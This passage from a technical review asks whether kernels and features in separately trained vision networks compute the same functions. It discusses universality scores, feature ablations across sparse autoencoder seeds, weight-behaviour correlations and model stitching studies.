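There are two reasons not to apply the figure directly to kernels. First, one dimension of similarity can draw on every unit in the layer, and one unit can contribute to many dimensions. Second, the importance score measures how much of the similarity table a dimension explains, not how much it affects the model's answers, so the model could still rely on a low-scoring dimension to distinguish two breeds of dog. A study that ablated kernels might find a stronger relationship.

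Mahner and colleagues also looked for the source of universality. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same images did not differ reliably, and neither accuracy nor size was of any help in predicting a model's average score. The training task had some effect. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, those that classified objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that worked on simple image properties, though all of them scored low compared with the full set. The controls suggest that most of what trained models share comes from learning:

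| Source of the dimensions | Average universality, scored against the trained models |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | 0.047 |
| Pixels of the photographs | 0.031 |
| Random noise | 0.030 |

Scored against one another, however, untrained networks averaged 0.223. Networks can therefore share structure before they have learned anything, but it is different structure.

Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in a visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people chose as the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world rather than the design of any model. That seems plausible, and it makes the finding about importance more interesting, because the idiosyncratic half of a model's dimensions contributes something too.

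### Important concepts that another network lacks

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, measure importance by its effect on a model's decisions, which is closer to ablation. They too compare combinations of units, which they call concepts. Their method has four steps:

1. For one class, such as blue jays, collect the photographs that either model assigns to it and cut them into patches.
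2. Decompose each model's activity for the patches into a small number of concepts, each with a strength for every patch.
3. Predict the strengths of one model's concepts from the other model's activity, using as few units as possible. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the similarity score.
4. Use the gradients of the model's output to estimate how much each concept contributes to its decision.

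In one of their examples, both models had a concept for the sky in the background, but the second model represented a concept for the blue jay's tail poorly. They compared four pairs of models, including ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, and found that some concepts with low similarity were still important to the decisions of the model they came from. This agrees with Mahner and colleagues' result, although the two studies measured importance differently. An important component may have no close counterpart, even in a model trained on the same images.

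Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that pictures can mislead about concepts too, since two concepts can share their top photographs and differ on all the others. Their regression makes this more likely, because it penalises large errors heavily and so fits the strongest examples best. They therefore show the patches where the regression's prediction is much too high or too low, as well as those where the concept is strongest. One could do the same for two kernels that are equally important and look alike.

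### The missing experiment

No study found so far directly tests whether equally important kernels in different networks compute the same function. A direct test would involve training several networks from different seeds, ranking their kernels by ablation or Shapley value, visualising the ones at the same rank, and measuring whether they respond to photographs more similarly than randomly chosen pairs do.

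Adamczewski and Park come nearest to testing this. They ranked the first-layer kernels of networks trained on digits, on clothing and on CIFAR-10, and displayed the feature maps of four important kernels and one unimportant kernel for each. The important kernels' maps looked smoother and highlighted particular parts of the object, such as opposite sides of the digit 0, while the unimportant kernels' maps were jagged or had no clear focus. Some important kernels covered different parts of the object and others overlapped. But the networks had learned from different images, and the study did not compare kernels between them. Important first-layer kernels in many networks could well produce smooth maps, but smoothness would not be enough to identify a kernel's counterpart in another network, since horizontal and vertical edge detectors can produce equally smooth maps.

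## Whether matched kernels do the same work in their networks

Two matched kernels can still affect their networks' outputs differently, because a kernel's effect on the output depends on the later layers. The size of this difference can also vary from one photograph to the next.

### The same response put to different uses

Take two networks, A and B, that contain identical detectors of stripes and of grass, with responses *s* and *g*. Their later layers compute the score for "zebra" differently:

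$$\text{A: } s+g\qquad\qquad \text{B: } \text{ReLU}(s+g-1)$$

The table shows each score before and after removing the stripe detector.

| Photograph | *s*, *g* | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 1, 1 | 2, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Zebra on a road | 1, 0 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Empty field | 0, 1 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 |

The two stripe detectors have a correlation of 1. Removing them lowers both networks' scores by 1 for the zebra on grass, but lowers only network A's score for the zebra on a road. Neither comparing the detectors' responses nor testing the ablation only on photographs of zebras on grass would reveal this difference.

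There is some evidence that trained networks differ in this way. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five small networks without convolutions to recognise handwritten digits. For each ordered pair, they rotated one network's last hidden layer to fit the other's as closely as possible, applied the same rotation to its final classifier, and used that classifier on the other network's activity. The classifier's average scores for each digit were enough to identify the network it came from in all 20 pairs. An imperfect rotation might explain part of the difference, and Truong and Phan do not claim that the difference would affect a network's behaviour after a transplant.

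### Similar weights and dissimilar behaviour

In *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner made the largest comparison of kernels with behaviour, using 329 ResNet20 networks for CIFAR-10. They trained 104 from scratch with various settings and made each of the other 225 by fine-tuning one of the 104 for ten more epochs (passes through the images) on differently distorted images.

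For each of the 53,956 pairs of networks, they computed one correlation for weights and one for behaviour. For the weights, they paired the kernels of each layer one to one by their weights and averaged the correlations. For behaviour, they measured each network's accuracy under eight distortions at various strengths: reduced contrast, coloured light, blur, a change of gamma (which brightens or darkens the mid-tones) and four kinds of noise. They then correlated the two networks' profiles, which are the lists of these accuracies. They did the same for 20 ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, including N1 and N2 in the table.

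| Design | Pair | Correlation of weights | Correlation of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | N16 and N17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ResNet20 | N14 and N16 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| ResNet20 | N01 and N10 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| ResNet20 | N01 and N04 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ResNet50 | N1 fine-tuned on low contrast, N1 fine-tuned on all distortions | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | N1 fine-tuned on all distortions, N2 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

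Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner expected networks with similar kernels to behave similarly, and they call the second and third rows puzzling. N14 and N16 have almost the same weights, yet N16 is better overall and N14 is better on noisy images. N01 and N10 have almost the same profile, although their weights are nearly unrelated.

Both puzzles are less surprising given how the networks were made. Among the ResNet50 networks in the published comparison, only N1 and its ten fine-tuned versions have nearly identical weights. N2, which started from its own random weights, correlates at 0.13 with each of them. The ResNet20 networks fall into similar blocks, with weight correlations of 0.99 or more inside a block and between 0.15 and 0.31 outside it, so the networks in each block very probably share a parent network too. If so, no two independently trained networks in the sample had similar weights,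 and pairs like N14 and N16 show how much a little extra training can change a network. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the part of one kernel that the other doesn't predict is √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 14% as large as the kernel's own variation, and such differences can build up over twenty layers.

The low correlations are just as hard to interpret. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner describe pairing whole kernels, but not reordering the slices inside them to match. The two versions of the two-channel network in the first section are equivalent, yet their second-layer weights, (2, 5) and (5, 2), have a correlation of −1. A correlation of 0.16 in a deep layer could therefore come from equivalent kernels, unrelated ones, or anything in between.

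The profiles are coarse. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 40% correlate perfectly with accuracies of 45%, 40% and 20%, and two networks that each classify half of the photographs correctly can be right about different halves. The profile also seems to depend heavily on which distortions a network was trained on. N2 was trained on all eight from the start, and the version of N1 with the same profile had been fine-tuned on all eight. The weights seem to depend mostly on where a network started, and the profile on what it was trained on. This would explain both kinds of mismatch without any paradox about kernels.

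### Transplanting a layer

In the same study, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested more directly what particular weights do. They found the layer that differed most between N1 and the version of N1 fine-tuned on all distortions. This layer, in the middle of the network, has 66,048 weights and biases, about 0.25% of the total. They copied it from the fine-tuned network into N1 and changed nothing else. N1's average accuracy over the distortions rose from 0.53 to 0.55, and its accuracy rose on every one. When they copied all the convolutional layers, N1 performed as well as the fine-tuned network, even though it kept its own final classifier.

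Unlike the correlations, the transplant is causal evidence, because changing the weights changed the behaviour. But it works only because parent and offspring number their channels in the same order. If the same layer were copied into N2, it would receive its input channels in an arbitrary order. The transplant also replaced a whole layer, so it doesn't show which kernels were responsible for the change.

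### Removing a feature and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026; a different Li from the 2015 comparison) studies single matched features. The features come from sparse autoencoders that describe a layer of a vision transformer, either DINOv2 or SigLIP. Each feature has a direction, which it adds to the layer's activity, and a strength for each image patch.

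Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds on the same layer, sampled 128 features from each, and used one-to-one matching of directions to pair every sampled feature with one in each of the other four autoencoders. That gives 2,560 pairs. The test of a pair has three steps:

1. Subtract the first feature's contribution from the layer, run the later layers, and record the change δ in the transformer's output for every patch of 500 photographs that neither autoencoder had trained on.
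2. Start again from the intact transformer, subtract the matched feature's contribution instead, and record the change δ′.
3. Compute the output error

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

The pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the two changes can differ by at most half the size of the first. A second change in the same direction as the first but half its size just passes. ε is 1 if the second ablation changes nothing, and 2 if it produces an equally large but unrelated change.

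| Layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 |

No pair passed in two of the three controls. The first matched the features to those of autoencoders whose directions stayed random during training (3,200 pairs per layer), and the second shuffled the matches among the trained features (4,608 pairs in all). In the third, which used autoencoders trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activity, 1 of 5,120 pairs passed. A lenient threshold therefore does not explain the passes outside the controls.

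The last column of the table is the most relevant to matched kernels. In a close match, the two features have similar directions and similar encoder weights (both cosines above 0.7). The encoder weights determine when a feature responds. Only close matches passed, but 11% to 41% of close matches failed. The share of passes also depends on the autoencoders. The autoencoders for layer 6 of DINOv2 had 552 features active on an average patch, compared with 76 for layer 11, and had the fewest close matches.

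Li tested whether a feature without a good match is split among several features of the other autoencoder, in which case removing those features together should reproduce its effect. Li replaced the match with up to eight features, and also with a weighted sum of all of them. For layer 11 of DINOv2, the number of passes rose only from 1,790 to 1,795 with the groups of up to eight and to 1,852 with the weighted sum. So in these autoencoders, groups of features rarely reproduce the effect of a feature that lacks a good match.

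### Why a moderately good match fails

One can also compare two features before the later layers have run. Let the first add *z**d* to the activity at a patch, where *z* is its strength and *d* its direction, and let the match add *z*′*d*′. Both directions have length 1, so expanding the square gives

$$\sum\|z'd'-zd\|^2=\sum z^2+\sum z'^2-2\,(d\cdot d')\sum zz'$$

Dividing by Σ*z*² turns this into the layer error:

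$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths over all patches, and *r* is the overall strength of the match divided by that of the first feature. With the same limit of 0.25, some examples are:

| *r* | *c* | ρ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | Fail |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Fail |
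| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 | Fail |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Pass, just |

In the first row, the two features point in exactly the same direction, but the pair fails badly because they are often active on different patches. When the strengths are equal, *c* times ρ has to be at least 0.875 for a pair to pass, which is far stricter than the correlation of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used for kernels in 2015. A cosine isn't quite a correlation, since it doesn't subtract the average. But the error in the second row is as large as if the second ablation had done nothing, which suggests that a match at 0.5 guarantees little.

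The layer error correctly predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs for each layer. In one of the wrong predictions, the pair had a layer error of 0.178, a clear pass, but an output error of 0.451, a clear fail, on photographs that were not used to select it. The two features added nearly the same thing to the layer, but the later layers greatly amplified the small difference.

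But such cases are rare here for a reason that doesn't apply to two networks. Both autoencoders describe one fixed transformer, so the same later layers process both features, whereas the two zebra networks had different later layers. Li's experiment tests whether two descriptions of a single network give the same account of what its parts do, and it involves no convolutional kernels. In a convolutional network, the counterpart of *d* would be the weights that the next layer applies to a kernel's response. In two separately trained networks, those weights lead to different channels, which one would have to match first. The output test would be easier to adapt, because networks trained on the same classes give scores that mean the same thing, and one could compare the changes in those scores photograph by photograph.

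### Feeding one network's layers into another

Model stitching does involve two separately trained networks, and usually convolutional ones. It joins the early layers of one network, A, to the later layers of another, B, and tests whether the combination still works. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. With *ℓ* as the layer where the networks meet, the stitched network computes

$$B_{>\ell}\big(S(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big)$$

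where *S* is the stitch, a layer that replaces each of B's input channels with a weighted sum of A's channels, using the same weights at every position. (This is a convolution with 1 × 1 kernels.) Training adjusts only the stitch and leaves A and B as they were. Without a stitch, the method would fail even for two networks that differ only in the numbering of their channels. With one, B's later layers should work about as well as before if A's channels, suitably mixed, can do the work of B's.

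Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched together pairs of CIFAR-10 networks of several designs, each pair started from different seeds. Wherever they made the join, the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. For two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one trained with labels and the other almost entirely without, the error rose by at most about 5 points. The stitched network did much worse when its early layers came from an untrained network, especially at later joins, so the stitch was not learning the task by itself. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues conclude that separately trained networks have essentially equivalent internal representations.

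Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found much the same for three convolutional designs. They also examined the stitches themselves, which brings the method closer to comparing single kernels. If every kernel in A had one counterpart in B, the best stitch would have one nonzero weight per channel, so in a layer with 64 channels more than 98% of its weights would be zero. They used a penalty to push the weights towards zero and measured accuracy. Accuracy collapsed at around 80% to 90% zeros when they fitted the stitch to reproduce B's own activity, but fell more gradually when they trained it on the task. They conclude that the relationship between two layers is usually not a one-to-one matching of units, which agrees with the view that networks share groups of features.

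In 2015, Li and colleagues could not predict the deeper layers of one network from another, possibly because their fitting had failed. Csiszárik and colleagues got much better results when they started from the exact least-squares solution instead of random weights. Even so, stitches fitted to B's activity did clearly worse than those trained on the task, and the fitted stitches' accuracy collapsed at several layers.

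### When a stitch succeeds for the wrong reason

That gap between the two kinds of stitch was an early sign of a problem. A stitch trained on the task only has to produce activity that lets B's later layers give the right answer, and that activity may differ from what B itself would have produced.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers at different depths in small ResNets. A late layer of one network could feed almost any earlier layer of another with high accuracy, although they had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a neighbour. The late layers may still have held all the detail that the earlier ones needed. Or the stitch may have produced unrealistic activity that happened to give the right class, which they call the hacking hypothesis. Their measurements did not settle which explanation is correct.

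Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, devised a test that any measure of similarity ought to pass. Within a single network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. They also checked how often each method picked out the corresponding layer of a network trained from another seed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the results were:

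| Method | Finds the same layer in one network | Finds the corresponding layer in another |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task, judged by accuracy | 64% | 35% |
| Stitch fitted to B's activity, judged by accuracy | 100% | 66% |
| Stitch fitted to B's activity, judged by the remaining distance | 100% | 93% |

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to B's later layers receiving activity unlike their normal input, and they recommend fitting the stitch to B's activity.

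The most serious criticism comes from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to name the colour of plain squares and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. Then they stitched the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network and trained the stitch to turn each colour into an assigned digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, while the digit network alone was 99% accurate on digits. The squares contained no shapes, so the two networks cannot have been using the same information. Random noise arranged in ten clusters worked as well as the colour network.

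In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers. The stitch had learned to convert the network's signal for one digit into its signal for another.

Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the early layers had already sorted the images into well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten such clusters to ten quite different places, regardless of what originally distinguished them. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the related point that the stitch only has to produce a small set of activity patterns sufficient for the right answers, and doesn't have to reproduce the rest of B's natural variation.

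On harder images, false successes depend on where the networks are joined. Smith and colleagues fed a network trained on ImageNet into one trained to recognise ten birds by their song. The combined network assigned ten kinds of object to the ten birds with 88% accuracy when the join was just before the final classifier, but only 15% when it was near the input. Clustered noise fed into an ImageNet network likewise failed at the two earliest joins and succeeded at all later ones. For networks trained on varied photographs, a successful stitch near the input is therefore better evidence of shared features than one near the output, though on the simple digit images even the early layers gave false successes. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good one.

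Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the method by accounting for image differences that don't affect each network's responses. For each training photograph, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's layer responds almost exactly as it does to the photograph. This resembles activation maximisation, but it matches a whole layer's activity instead of maximising one unit's response. B may respond quite differently to the new image than to the photograph. They then train the stitch on the new images, with B's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs.

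If A responds only to colour, the new image will have the photograph's colour but may not have its shapes. If B depends on shape, its responses to the new image won't fit the photograph, and the stitch learned from them will work badly on real photographs. If both networks respond to the same features, the substitution should make little difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues also stop using accuracy and instead measure how closely the stitched network and B agree on the probability of every class for each photograph, which avoids the main weakness of an accuracy profile.

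The new test distinguished ResNet-18 networks that relied on different cues but had looked compatible under ordinary stitching. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause errors) are also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. Like every form of stitching, the test compares whole layers. A good score would make it more likely that some mixture of A's kernels can do the work of a given kernel in B, but it would not identify a single kernel in A that does that work alone.
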